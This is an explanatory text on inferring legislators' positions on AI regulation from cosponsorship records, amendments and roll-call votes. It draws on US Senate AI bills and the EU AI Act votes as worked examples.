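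Members also have more freedom over what they cosponsor than over how they vote. Talbert and Potoski (2002), in *Setting the Legislative Agenda*, argue that party leaders and committee chairs put less pressure on members at the cosponsorship stage. House members told Talbert and Potoski that when voting on minor issues, they often rushed to the floor and followed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down from their leaders. When asked how they chose bills to cosponsor, they mentioned staff, colleagues, lobbyists and the interests of their districts. Still, Dobson and Lollis note that party leaders increasingly judge success by what they deny the other party, which gives members a reason not to cosponsor its bills.

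### From signatures to positions

The analyst starts with a table of members and bills, and enters 1 if a member sponsored or cosponsored a bill and 0 if she did not. Suppose four members sign four AI bills as follows:

| Member | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | Bill 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

A shares two bills with B, one with C and none with D, so it makes sense to put A and D at opposite ends of a scale. Principal component analysis, which Jacobson and colleagues used on their survey of state legislators, does this by giving each bill a weight. The weights are chosen to spread the members' scores as widely as possible while keeping the overall size of the weights fixed. Here they are in the proportions −1.62, −1, 1 and 1.62. A member's score is the sum of the weights of the bills she signed, which gives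 −2.62 for A, −1.62 for B, 1.62 for C and 2.62 for D. This scale accounts for about 75% of the variation in the table. The calculation uses no information about what the bills would do, so the analyst has to read them to find out what the scale means.

A fifth member who signed none of the bills would score 0, halfway between B and C. She would look like a moderate even if she opposed all four bills or had never heard of them. In a larger table, 0 would usually not fall exactly in the middle, but everyone who signed nothing would still get that score.

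The best-known score of this type comes from GovTrack, a website that follows Congress. Members who cosponsor similar sets of bills get similar scores, according to GovTrack's explanation, which Oklahoma Political Scores reproduces in *Ideology Analysis of Members of Congress* (2017). The method is principal component analysis, according to Participedia, an online collection of case studies on public participation. GovTrack also calculates a leadership score from who cosponsors whose bills, as O'Reilly's *Case Study* describes.

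GovTrack's *2019 Report Cards* present the ideology score as a left-right scale that reflects the main ideological difference or differences among members, and warn that it captures only a small part of reality. They give no margin of error and acknowledge that scores fluctuate significantly because of limited data. GovTrack doesn't calculate a score for members who introduced fewer than 10 bills, counting bills on any subject, or who have a low leadership score. An AI version with the same rule would leave out almost everyone. The existing score covers all subjects, so as a measure of positions on AI it has the same limits as a general roll-call score.

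Researchers can also apply roll-call models such as NOMINATE to cosponsorship data by treating a signature as a yes and a missing signature as a no. More recent work, such as *A Statistical Model of Bipartite Networks* (Lo, Olivella and Imai, 2025), treats signatures as links in a network of legislators and bills.

### Comparisons with roll-call scores

Cosponsorship and votes mostly place legislators similarly on the main left-right division. Alemán and colleagues (2009), in *Comparing Cosponsorship and Roll-Call Ideal Points*, estimated positions from both records in the US House and Argentina's Chamber of Deputies, and found that the two sets of estimates were strongly correlated. This supports using cosponsorship as data, but a score that closely matches the left-right score adds little to it.

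Talbert and Potoski found that cosponsorship also contains other divisions. They applied NOMINATE to the House of 1993–96, using 2,415 roll calls and 6,455 bills with at least one cosponsor. They counted a dimension as significant if it improved the proportional reduction in error by more than 2% and had a recognisable meaning. Cosponsorship had four such dimensions in 1993–94 and three in 1995–96. For votes, only a second dimension passed the 2% threshold. (Talbert and Potoski describe voting as one-dimensional, although the threshold alone would suggest two.)

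The main cosponsorship dimension was party and ideology. The others covered crime, foreign affairs and civil rights; farming and the environment; and fiscal policy. If disagreement about AI cuts across party lines, cosponsorship is therefore a more promising way to detect it than votes.

Some of these extra dimensions may measure attention more than disagreement. Members' positions on the farming and environment dimension were related to how rural their districts were and how many people there worked in mining. A member from a large city who signs no farm bills may have other priorities, but the model counts each missing signature as a no. An AI dimension could likewise separate members who work on technology from those who don't, while showing little about what either group wants.

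Many AI bills also have too few cosponsors for this method. Talbert and Potoski left out bills that fewer than 2.5% of the House had cosponsored, so a bill needed at least 11 cosponsors. In July 2026, the first 12 bills in the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, averaged just over two cosponsors. Applying the 2.5% rule to each chamber would leave two of the 12, both in the Senate.

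Cosponsorship can help with a different problem. A roll call reveals a cutpoint, but not where the bill and the status quo are. A cutpoint of 0.3 fits a bill at 0.6 and a status quo of 0, but it also fits a bill at 0.4 and a status quo of 0.2. Peress (2013), in *Estimating Proposal and Status Quo Locations Using Voting and Cosponsorship Data*, scales votes and signatures together, which places bills and amendments on the same scale as members. If the chamber amended the bill, the location of the last successful amendment gives the bill's final position. Because the cutpoint is halfway between the two options, the status quo is then

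2 × cutpoint − position of the bill

or 2 × 0.3 − 0.6 = 0 in the first case. Crosson, Furnas and Lorenz add the positions that interest groups take and apply a joint model to 1,007 bills.

Such estimates would be valuable for AI, where the status quo moves as states pass laws. But making them requires a vote with a well-measured cutpoint. After a 99–1 vote or a party-line vote, the cutpoint could be anywhere in a wide range, and any error in the cutpoint produces an error twice as large in the estimate of the status quo.

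### Early and late signatures

Some members sign a bill before it is introduced and others months afterwards. *Disentangling Active and Passive Cosponsorship in the U.S. Congress* (Russo, Gote and colleagues, 2022) calls a signature *active* if it is on record when the bill is introduced and *passive* if the member adds it later. Of the roughly 616,000 signatures in the paper's data for 2011–18, 47% were active.

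Russo and colleagues trained a model on the texts of bills and speeches and on the links between legislators to produce a numerical profile of every legislator and bill. The model distinguished active from passive signatures with an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.88, compared with 0.75 for a method that used legislators' ideology scores and the topics of bills. The profiles of active cosponsors tended to resemble the sponsor's, while those of passive cosponsors were closer to the bill's. The researchers conclude that active cosponsors are backing a colleague and passive cosponsors the bill's content.

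The evidence for these motives is indirect, since similar profiles don't show why anyone signed. Sponsors choose whom to approach before they introduce a bill and probably start with allies. Active cosponsors would then resemble the sponsor even if all of them signed because they liked the bill.

Legislators can also sign in response to earlier signatures. Schilling, Matthews and Kreitzer (2023), in *Timing Their Positions*, studied more than 73,000 bills in the Texas legislature from 1997 to 2020. On everyday bills, legislators signed sooner if both parties already showed substantial support, defined as at least 20% of the cosponsors from each. On major bills, they signed sooner if more members of their own party had signed. A passive cosponsor may therefore be following colleagues as well as judging the text.

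### What a missing signature means

A member who hasn't signed a bill might oppose it, but she might also not have noticed it or been asked to sign it. She might even support it but prefer not to sign. Schilling and colleagues cite Desposato, Kearney and Crisp (2011) on how challengers and the media can draw attention to a member's signature on the "wrong" bill. They also note that members of Congress cosponsor only 3% to 5% of bills, and members don't oppose all the rest.

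How much a missing signature reveals depends on how often supporters sign. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that a member supports a group of five similar AI bills, and then finds that she signed none of them. If opponents never sign, and a supporter signs each bill with probability s, the chance that she is a supporter becomes

0.6(1 − s)⁵ / (0.6(1 − s)⁵ + 0.4)

If supporters sign 10% of the time, 59% of them would sign none of the five bills, so the chance that a legislator who signed none is a supporter falls only to 47%. If supporters sign half the time, only 3% of them would sign none, and that chance falls to 4%.

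The lower rate is probably more realistic. A member who supports 40% of all bills but signs only 4% signs a tenth of the bills she supports. At that rate, she would have to leave 25 similar bills unsigned before the chance that she supported them fell below 10%.

The formula also assumes that the five decisions are independent, which makes the missing signatures look more informative than they are. Suppose half of the supporters never hear from the sponsors and never sign, while the other half sign each bill half the time. Supporters then sign 25% of the time on average, for which the formula gives a 26% chance of support. But a supporter who signed none of the bills probably belongs to the half that nobody asked. Accounting for this raises the chance to 44%.

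A signature is much stronger evidence of a member's position than a missing signature. Suppose supporters sign 10% of the time and opponents 0.5% of the time, perhaps as a favour to the sponsor. A signature then raises the chance that a member supports the bill from 60% to 97%, while a missing signature lowers it only to 58%. Cosponsor lists are therefore much better at identifying supporters than opponents. Knowing whom the sponsor approached would help a great deal, because a member who didn't sign after a personal request is more likely to have made a decision about the bill.

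### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025 for himself and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). It is one of the more demanding AI bills in Congress. According to *S. 2938*, a summary from the advocacy campaign site Legisletter, developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. Anyone who deployed such a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to prepare oversight options, including nationalisation, for extreme cases.

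The bill had two cosponsors in June 2026. According to PolicyRisk, another site that follows legislation, Blumenthal joined on the day the bill was introduced and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, joined on 19 March 2026.

Russo and colleagues' interpretation implies that Blumenthal was backing Hawley, while Blackburn was backing the bill's content. That seems wrong for Blumenthal, who looks more like a co-author. FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* quotes him calling the bill "our legislation", and Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that he and Hawley pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026.

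The interpretation is more plausible for Blackburn, who had led the effort to remove the moratorium on state AI laws in July 2025. Her signature is more informative about her position than her vote on the moratorium, because 98 other senators voted the same way, while nobody else joined Hawley and Blumenthal's bill in the nearly six months before she signed.

The number of cosponsors is very weak evidence of how many senators support the bill. If supporters sign half the time, two signatures would suggest about four supporters besides Hawley. If they sign 10% of the time, the estimate is about 20, and at 3% it is about 67, which would be enough for cloture.

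For individual senators, an analyst has to rely on other evidence. In June 2026, neither Ted Cruz nor Maria Cantwell had signed on to the bill, so an analyst using a scaling model would enter 0 for both. Cruz has campaigned to limit AI regulation, so he probably opposes the bill. Cantwell fought the moratorium, so her missing signature is harder to interpret. She might object to giving the Department of Energy this role, prefer a different bill or not have considered this one.

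The group of sponsors also fits the left-right scale badly, because two conservative Republicans and a liberal Democrat signed and nobody between them did. This might be evidence of a separate scale, measuring wariness of AI companies, on which all three rank high. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's support for new AI rules as at odds with much of his party and the White House. But Hawley and Blumenthal also work together on other AI bills, such as the GUARD Act on chatbots. If an analyst scaled only AI bills, these joint bills would place the two senators close together even if they agreed on little else about AI.

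The number of cosponsors is a poor guide to what a bill would require, as a comparison of S. 2938 with three other bills shows. The figures for those three come from American Action Forum's July 2026 list.

| Bill | Sponsor | What it would do | Cosponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Hawley (R), Senate | Require federal testing of the most powerful AI systems | 2 |
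| CHATBOT Act | Cruz (R), Senate | Require family accounts for children and parental consent for teenagers who use chatbots | 3 |
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks (R), Senate | Improve data and forecasts on AI's effects on jobs | 4 |
| American Leadership in AI Act | Lieu (D), House | Set up a federal centre for AI standards, fund research and protect whistleblowers | 4 |

A difference of two signatures in the table is not evidence that senators prefer collecting data on jobs to testing AI systems, because one sponsor may simply have asked more colleagues. The chambers also differ in size. Banks had signatures from 4% of the other senators, while Lieu had them from less than 1% of the other House members.

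Counting the AI bills a member has cosponsored would be no better. A senator who cosponsored Banks's bill, which mostly pays for research, would get the same credit as one who cosponsored Hawley's, which could keep a company's product off the market.

### Cosponsors and a bill's progress

Some evidence suggests that cosponsorship helps predict what happens to a bill. Schilling and colleagues explain that party leaders look at the number and mix of cosponsors to judge how much time and effort a bill will take to pass. Dobson and Lollis, who review earlier research but don't test it themselves, report that broad coalitions help bills through committee and predict which ones reach the floor. Members who work across party lines also get a larger share of their bills into law.

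These findings don't mean that adding cosponsors to a bill would make it pass. Members like to cosponsor bills they expect to succeed. Sponsors may also drop important provisions to win support, and the weaker bill might pass more easily with or without the extra names. In 2019, a Texas senator proposed raising the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. Four Republicans and four Democrats cosponsored the bill the next day, and it became law within months. Their early support may have helped, or it may only have reflected how little opposition there was.

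Measures of bipartisanship can also mislead when a bill has few cosponsors. Dobson and Lollis calculate the share of a bill's original cosponsors who come from the other party, then average this across a member's bills. S. 2938 would score 100%, because its only original cosponsor was a Democrat. A bill with 20 original cosponsors, eight of them from the other party, would score 40%, despite having much wider support. Counting later signatures, as some ratings of legislators do, would lower the figure for S. 2938 to 50%, because another Republican joined it. Dobson and Lollis reduce this problem by pulling members' scores toward the chamber average when they are based on little data.

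Who cosponsors a bill can matter more than how many do. When S. 2938 was referred to the Commerce Committee, none of its recorded supporters sat on the committee. Blackburn, who signed later, is a member and chairs a subcommittee. Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026) suggests that her support might be enough to get the bill considered, though opposition from the AI industry could still stop it. In June 2026, three months after she signed, Legisletter still listed no action on the bill since its referral. Forecasting models can include a cosponsor's committee seat among other factors, but Cruz, the committee's chair, does not have to schedule a markup, however many cosponsors a bill has.

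## What amendments add

Legislators choose the wording of the amendments they offer, so the record shows which change each one asked for, sometimes down to a single clause. Cosponsorship shows only whether they signed a text that somebody else wrote. If the chamber holds a roll call on an amendment, the record also shows which of two versions of the bill each member chose.

Amendment authorship and votes have different limitations, so an analyst should treat them as separate measures. Authorship provides no information about members who write no amendments. A roll call covers everyone who takes part, but someone else chose the two options, and members may vote based on what they expect to happen afterward.

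### What an author asks for

Suppose a bill is at 0.8 on the earlier scale of AI rules, and a legislator offers an amendment that would cut it to 0.4. If she prefers her version to the original, her ideal point is below the midpoint, 0.6. It may not be 0.4, because legislators also ask for more than they expect to get, write amendments to please supporters, or look for a version that can pass. If she expected the chamber to adopt whatever she wrote, 0.4 would be the right estimate, since she could have chosen any number.

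Authorship of an amendment can separate members whose votes look the same. Marsha Blackburn offered the Senate amendment of July 2025 that removed the moratorium on state AI laws. Her authorship distinguishes her from the 51 other Republicans who voted for it. Political scientists have also built the identity of a measure's proposer into their models, as in work by John Londregan that Clinton and Meirowitz (2003) mention in *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis*.

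### A weakening amendment that rescues a bill

Suppose five legislators have ideal points of 0.1, 0.15, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The status quo is at 0, the bill is at 0.8, and the amendment would weaken the bill to 0.4. The chamber votes first on the amendment and then on the bill.

| Legislator | Bill at 0.8, or nothing | Bill at 0.4, or nothing | Amendment, voting sincerely | Amendment, voting strategically |
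|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | no | yes | no |
| 0.15 | no | no | yes | no |
| 0.3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Result | fails 2–3 | passes 3–2 | passes 4–1 | passes 3–2 |

Legislators who vote sincerely on the amendment compare 0.4 with 0.8, and only the one at 0.9 votes no, because she is the only one closer to 0.8. Legislators who think ahead know that the bill will fail without the amendment and pass with it, so for them the vote on the amendment is a choice between 0.4 and 0. The legislator at 0.9 then votes to weaken the bill because it would otherwise fail, and the two opponents of regulation vote against the amendment because they want the bill to fail.

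An analyst who treats the strategic votes as sincere will get these positions backwards. The amendment weakens the rules, so the legislator at 0.9 appears to want weaker rules, and the two opponents appear to defend strict ones.

Authorship could mislead in the same way. The legislator at 0.3, whose vote decides the outcome, prefers any bill below 0.6 to no bill. The legislator at 0.9 could therefore write an amendment that cuts the bill from 0.8 to 0.59, and it would pass. The chamber's strongest supporter of regulation would then be on record as writing and voting for a weaker bill.

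An item-response model can avoid the reversal if it has enough other votes to establish the order of the legislators. Strategic voting splits them at 0.2, with every yes vote above that point, while sincere voting splits them at 0.6, with every yes vote below it. Because both patterns fit that order without error, the model's good fit would not show whether legislators had voted sincerely. To find that out, the analyst has to know what the amendment would have done and what legislators expected to happen next.

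Inferring positions from votes is harder when only some members vote strategically. Suppose the two opponents do so while the legislator at 0.9 votes sincerely. All three vote no, the amendment fails 2–3, and then the bill fails too. Her vote has helped bring about the outcome she likes least. The roll call also has the ends-against-the-middle pattern, which can pull her estimated position toward the opponents'.

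### Using the order of the votes

The standard estimation methods ignore the order in which a chamber votes, so shuffling the roll calls would not change the scores. Clinton and Meirowitz (2001), in *Agenda Constrained Legislator Ideal Points and the Spatial Voting Model*, argue that this throws away useful information, because what a no vote means depends on what has already passed.

The first Congress, for example, considered paying 3%, 4% or 6% interest on debt from the Revolutionary War. If the rate is 6% unless a proposal passes, and the chamber votes on 3% and then on 4%, the effect of a vote for 4% depends on the first result. It is a vote to lower the rate from 6% if the 3% proposal failed, or to raise it from 3% if that proposal passed. Senator Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut, whose state had paid off most of its debts, generally wanted a low rate, so he could be expected to support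 4% in the first case and oppose it in the second.

Clinton and Meirowitz therefore constrain the model so that a no vote is a vote for the last proposal that passed, or for the original status quo if none has passed. In one dimension, 108 roll calls would normally involve 216 policy positions, two for each roll call. The constraint reduces this to 109, one for each proposal and one for the original status quo.

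The same reasoning can reveal where bills are. Suppose the five legislators vote sincerely, and the analyst knows that the status quo is 0 and that the cutpoints are 0.6 on the amendment and 0.2 on final passage. The midpoint calculation used earlier to locate a status quo then puts the amended bill at

2 × 0.2 − 0 = 0.4

and the original bill at

2 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.8

If the legislators vote strategically, the cutpoint on the amendment is also 0.2. The second calculation then gives 2 × 0.2 − 0.4 = 0, which implies that the original bill would have changed nothing. The legislators do expect no change from the original bill, because they expect it to fail. But an analyst who assumed sincere voting, as the 2001 method does, would be badly wrong about what was in the bill.

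Clinton and Meirowitz tried the method on the House of 1789–91, which voted on 108 proposals and passed 51. Adding the constraint hardly changed legislators' ideal points overall, and the estimates with and without it had a correlation of 0.97. Some individuals did move, such as Theodore Sedgwick and William Floyd, who were clearly apart in the standard estimates but almost indistinguishable in the new ones. The cutpoints changed much more, with a correlation of 0.25.

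The proposals' estimated positions were very uncertain. For 26 of the 51 that passed, the 95% interval covered the whole range of legislators' estimated positions. Clinton and Meirowitz suggest that one dimension may have been too few, or that members had traded votes across issues.

They expect the method to be most useful for a single policy area with a few closely related votes, which seems to describe AI. But it would probably help more with placing bills than with ranking legislators, and it needs a series of votes on the same subject in the same chamber, which Congress has rarely held on AI.

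Their 2003 article tests whether everybody votes sincerely instead of assuming it. If all five legislators think ahead, a yes on the amendment and a yes on final passage both lead to 0.4, while a no on either leads to 0. The analyst estimates one model in which the two yes positions must be equal, as must the two no positions, and another in which they can differ, then checks whether requiring equality makes the fit much worse. If it does, the members probably didn't foresee the outcome, or didn't act on it.

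### Killer amendments

Legislators can also use an amendment to defeat a bill. A *killer amendment*, if adopted, causes a bill that previously had majority support to fail. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins) sets out three conditions. A majority must prefer the bill to the status quo, a majority must prefer the amended bill to the original, and a majority must prefer the status quo to the amended bill.

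These majorities go round in a circle, which cannot happen if everybody votes sincerely on a single scale with the usual preferences. It can happen when an amendment brings in a second issue. Suppose a bill would set federal safety rules for AI, and an amendment would add preemption of state laws. Three members rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
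| A | Rules only | No law | Rules with preemption |
| B | Rules with preemption | Rules only | No law |
| C | No law | Rules with preemption | Rules only |

A and B would pass the bill without the amendment, so C offers the preemption amendment. B votes for it because she prefers the bill with preemption. A then joins C to defeat the amended bill, and the result is no bill, which is C's first choice and B's last.

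B could have prevented this by voting against an amendment she liked. In theory, killer amendments should therefore always fail if the bill's supporters can foresee their effect. Finocchiaro and Jenkins discuss two reasons why one might still succeed. Members may not know enough about each other's preferences, or B may feel that she cannot explain the vote to her constituents. If she has promised them to stop a patchwork of state laws, a vote against preemption looks like a broken promise, even if it would have saved the bill.

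A one-dimensional version also exists, but it requires some legislators to vote strategically. Suppose the five legislators from the earlier example are considering a bill at 0.4, and an amendment would strengthen it to 0.8. Only the legislator at 0.9 prefers 0.8 to 0.4. If the two opponents of regulation vote with her, the amendment passes 3–2 and the strengthened bill then fails 2–3. The opponents are left on record as supporting the strictest version. According to Finocchiaro and Jenkins, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal found little sign that this happens often.

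Everyone who has counted successful killer amendments of any kind thinks they are rare, but how rare is disputed. Wilkerson (1999), in *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, examined 76 alleged killer amendments from 1993 to 1996 and could not attribute any bill's defeat to them. He also found very little identifiable strategic voting. Jenkins and Munger (2003), in *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress*, added two successful cases from the years after the Civil War. Every successful killer amendment known at the time was about race.

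Finocchiaro and Jenkins searched more widely for killer amendments, starting with the 134 measures that the House defeated on recorded final-passage votes from 1953 to 2004. The House had amended 26 of these by roll call. They checked whether the votes involved two dimensions, and whether the amendment and the final vote divided members along different lines. This left one likely killer and seven measures with possible ones. After studying the possible cases individually, they concluded that five amendments looked like true killers, four of them new to the literature. Five killers in 134 defeats is under 4%. They could not identify bills that leaders kept off the floor because somebody threatened a killer amendment, so the count may understate how much the tactic matters.

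The likely killer amendment was the Powell amendment of 1956, which would have denied school construction money to states that did not comply with the Supreme Court's ruling against segregation. The House adopted it and then defeated the amended bill by 224 to 194. Sceptics doubt that the original bill had a majority, since the House did not vote on it. But Finocchiaro and Jenkins cite later work by Evans and colleagues on the Democrats' private vote counts, which found that enough southern Democrats supported the original bill or leaned towards it for it to have passed easily.

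Clinton and Meirowitz asked whether members expected the defeat. If they did, a yes on the amendment and a no on the amended bill both meant no federal aid to them, so the two votes should have the same position. The researchers used 452 roll calls from three Congresses to estimate the two positions separately for Republicans, southern Democrats and other Democrats. The positions were clearly different for both groups of Democrats and closer for Republicans, and a model that forced them to be equal fitted much worse. Some of the estimates were imprecise, but they give no strong sign that members expected the amendment to kill the bill.

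This is consistent with the private vote counts, because an amendment can kill a bill even if few of the members who vote for the amendment expect it to.

The evidence suggests that analysts can usually treat votes on AI amendments as legislators' real positions on those amendments. Finocchiaro and Jenkins expect an amendment that succeeds in killing a bill to split the majority party, attract public attention and be easy to understand. Preemption splits Republicans, but it is hard to explain to voters. An amendment on chatbots and children, or on sexual deepfakes, would be much easier to explain and much harder to vote against, whatever its effect on the rest of the bill.

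### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has a much fuller amendment record than the AI bills in Congress. The European Commission proposed the law in 2021, and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) tabled thousands of amendments. Parliament voted on a negotiating position in June 2023, bargained with the national governments, and voted on the negotiated text in March 2024. In 2026 it voted on changes to the law.

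One of the main disputes was over remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a crowd. In May 2023, Parliament's two lead committees adopted a text that banned live identification in public spaces. Police could still identify people from recordings when prosecuting serious crimes, if a judge agreed, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. Negotiators from all seven political groups had agreed to the bans, according to *European Parliament draws red line against biometric surveillance society* (2023) by the digital rights group EDRi.

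The European People's Party (EPP), the large centre-right group, then tabled amendments for the full Parliament to vote on. Agence Europe, a news service, reported that this surprised other members, because the group had already obtained the exception for recordings as part of a compromise. Euronews (2023) describes an EPP amendment that would have let police use live identification to search for missing people, prevent a terrorist attack, or find criminals wanted under a European arrest warrant. Parliament rejected it.

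Whether this amendment weakened the law depends on which text it is compared with. It was weaker than the committees' text, but Jeroen Lenaers, an EPP member, presented it as a return to the Commission's original proposal, which had also allowed targeted exceptions. For a vote in June 2023, the committees' text is the right comparison because it would remain if the amendment failed.

On the same day, Parliament voted on whether to go further than the committees' text by banning automated surveillance of people's behaviour. *Historic vote* (2023), a statement by Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party MEP who supported the ban, gives the result as 277 for, 306 against and 38 abstentions.

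Two failed amendments in opposite directions can show roughly where a chamber's majority is. Suppose the committees' text was at 0.6, the EPP's weaker version at 0.4 and the stricter version with the extra ban at 0.8. The cutpoints would be 0.5 and 0.7. If members voted sincerely, most were above 0.5 because they rejected the weaker version, and most were below 0.7 because they rejected the stricter one, so the median member was between the two cutpoints. This puts identifying people and monitoring their behaviour on one scale, which is only an approximation.

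The vote on behavioural surveillance was also the only one below that split members almost evenly.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023, committees: negotiating position | 84 | 7 | 12 |
| June 2023: ban on automated behavioural surveillance | 277 | 306 | 38 |
| June 2023: negotiating position | 499 | 28 | 93 |
| March 2024: final Act | 523 | 46 | 49 |
| March 2026, committees: position on changing the Act | 101 | 9 | 8 |
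| March 2026: position on changing the Act | 569 | 45 | 23 |
| June 2026: final changes | 423 | 57 | 174 |

*European Parliament vote pushes AI Act significant step forward*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that only 28 members voted against the whole negotiating position in June 2023. So at least 249 of the 277 members who had wanted to ban behavioural surveillance did not oppose the text without that ban. An analyst with only the vote on the whole text could not distinguish them from most of the members who had voted against the ban.

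The final Act went some way toward the EPP's position. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* announcement of March 2024 says that police may use live identification in narrowly defined situations, under strict safeguards. Its examples are a targeted search for a missing person and the prevention of a terrorist attack, two of the three cases in the amendment that Parliament had rejected nine months earlier. Since only 46 members voted against the final text, many who had opposed the exceptions in June 2023 must have accepted them when the alternative was to reject the whole agreement. An analyst who judged the EPP's influence by whether Parliament adopted its amendments would record a defeat here, even though the group largely got what it had proposed.

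#### The votes of 2026

In March 2026, Parliament backed a proposal to delay some of the Act's rules on high-risk AI and ease others for companies. Members also wanted to ban "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*). The lead committees had approved similar proposals earlier that month (European Parliament, *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*). Parliament and the governments reached a deal on 7 May. In *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, Köver (2026) describes the deal as weakening and considerably delaying some of industry's obligations while adding the ban.

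Members approved the deal in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the governments' final approval on 29 June.

Under Clinton and Meirowitz's rule about the order of votes, the text that passed in March 2024 became the status quo for the votes of 2026. Suppose that having no AI law is at 0, the original Act is at 0.6, and the amended Act is at 0.5. A sincere yes in 2024 puts a member above 0.3 and a sincere yes in June 2026 puts her below 0.55, so a member who voted yes both times is between the two. If an analyst coded both votes as support for AI regulation, she would look like one of its strongest supporters.

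The calculation works only for members who served in both Parliaments, because Europe held elections in June 2024. It also leaves out the ban on nudifier apps, which made the law stricter. A member might have voted yes in 2026 because of the ban, the delays or both.

The changes lost support between March and June. Votes in favour fell by 146, while abstentions rose by 151 and votes against by only 12. Standard methods usually treat abstentions as missing data, which would discard 27% of the positions members took in June. Some members who abstained may have liked the ban but not the delays, and others may have wanted deeper cuts. The totals can't separate these groups, but the same members' votes on individual amendments might.

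### Predicting which amendments a committee accepts

Most amendments to an EU law never get a recorded vote in the full Parliament, so researchers have turned to what committees do with them. Victor Kristof, Matthias Grossglauser and Patrick Thiran model this in *War of Words* (2020) and *War of Words II* (2021). *War of Words* uses about 450,000 edits that MEPs proposed over ten years. In the researchers' model, each edit has to beat both the existing text and any rival edits to the same passage.

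In simplified form, the chance that a committee accepts an edit is

P(accepted) = eˢ / (eˢ + eʳ + the same term for each rival edit)

Here s is the influence of the MEP who proposed the edit, and r is the law's resistance to change. If s is 1 and r is 1.5, an edit without rivals has a 38% chance of success. A rival edit from an equally influential MEP lowers this to 27%. The model estimates s and r from data on which edits succeeded, much as an item-response model estimates ideal points and cutpoints from votes.

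The second paper adds the text of the edits, as well as facts about the edits, the MEPs and the laws. It also allows an MEP's success to vary by law.

Accuracy figures for such models need the same correction as those for roll calls. If committees reject most edits, a model that always predicts rejection would be right most of the time.

The models measure MEPs' success in getting amendments adopted, not their positions on AI. An MEP who proposes only small corrections may score as highly influential, while one who proposes major changes may score low because committees reject them. The MEPs who lead the negotiations on a law also have an advantage. For the AI Act, these were Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, so their success would reflect that role more than how strict they wanted the rules to be.

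Still, the approach could be useful for AI laws, because it shows which proposed changes have a chance of getting into the text. The dataset released with the second paper covers 104,996 amendments to 347 laws from the 2014–19 parliamentary term, or about 300 per law. It ends before the Commission proposed the AI Act, which attracted far more than 300. A model trained on ordinary laws might therefore underestimate how many rival edits each amendment would face. A proposed change that fails in Parliament can also return in negotiations with governments, as the dispute over live biometric identification shows.

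### When a lobbyist wrote the text

All of this assumes that an amendment reflects the views of the member who tabled it. If she copied it from a company or campaign group, the text reflects what that organisation asked for. Her decision to table it is still evidence of her views, but it is more like cosponsoring a bill than writing one.

Copying matters most when an analyst counts amendments or compares their wording. Suppose the analyst's initial estimate of an MEP's position has a standard deviation of 1, and each amendment the MEP writes independently adds 1 to the precision (the inverse of the variance). Twenty such amendments would reduce the standard deviation to 1/√21, or about 0.22. But if the MEP pasted all 20 from one trade association's paper without choosing among them, she made only one decision, so the standard deviation should fall only to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

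Copied text can also make MEPs look more alike than they are. If ten members table the same paragraph, a model that compares wording will place them close together, even if they agree on little else about AI.

Researchers can look for links between lobbies and legislators by comparing amendments with what lobbies publish. *Studying Lobby Influence in the European Parliament* (2023) compares lobbies' position papers with MEPs' speeches and amendments from 2014–19. It summarises 88,853 of the amendments so that similar requests can be matched even if their wording differs. The summaries leave out amendments that delete whole articles, although deleting an article can be the clearest request for less regulation.

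A match between an amendment and a lobby's position paper doesn't show that the lobby changed the MEP's mind. She may have agreed already and used the lobby's text to save time, or both may have taken the idea from somebody else. If the amendment came before the position paper, she can't have copied it from there. If she tables six of a paper's 20 proposals and leaves out the rest, her choice of those six is better evidence of her own views than their wording.

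## Forecasting whether an AI bill becomes law

Ideal points help most in predicting how a particular senator will vote on an AI bill. They help less in predicting whether the bill would pass if leaders held a vote, and very little in predicting whether it will become law, because most bills never get a vote.

### From one senator's vote to the result

In the 1999–2000 House, the standard one-dimensional model classified about 90% of individual votes correctly. A real forecast would do worse, because the model classified the same votes used to estimate each roll call's cutpoint. Before a vote, a forecaster has to guess the cutpoint from the bill's text, its sponsors and earlier votes on similar bills, and Congress has held few votes on AI.

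When the count is close, better estimates for individual members can change the forecast a lot. For example, suppose a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, where 50 senators are certain to vote yes, 35 are certain to vote no, and the other 15 each have a 60% chance of voting yes. If those 15 decide independently, the bill has a 40% chance of getting the ten votes it still needs. If the forecaster learns that each of them is 70% likely to vote yes, the bill's chance rises to 72%.

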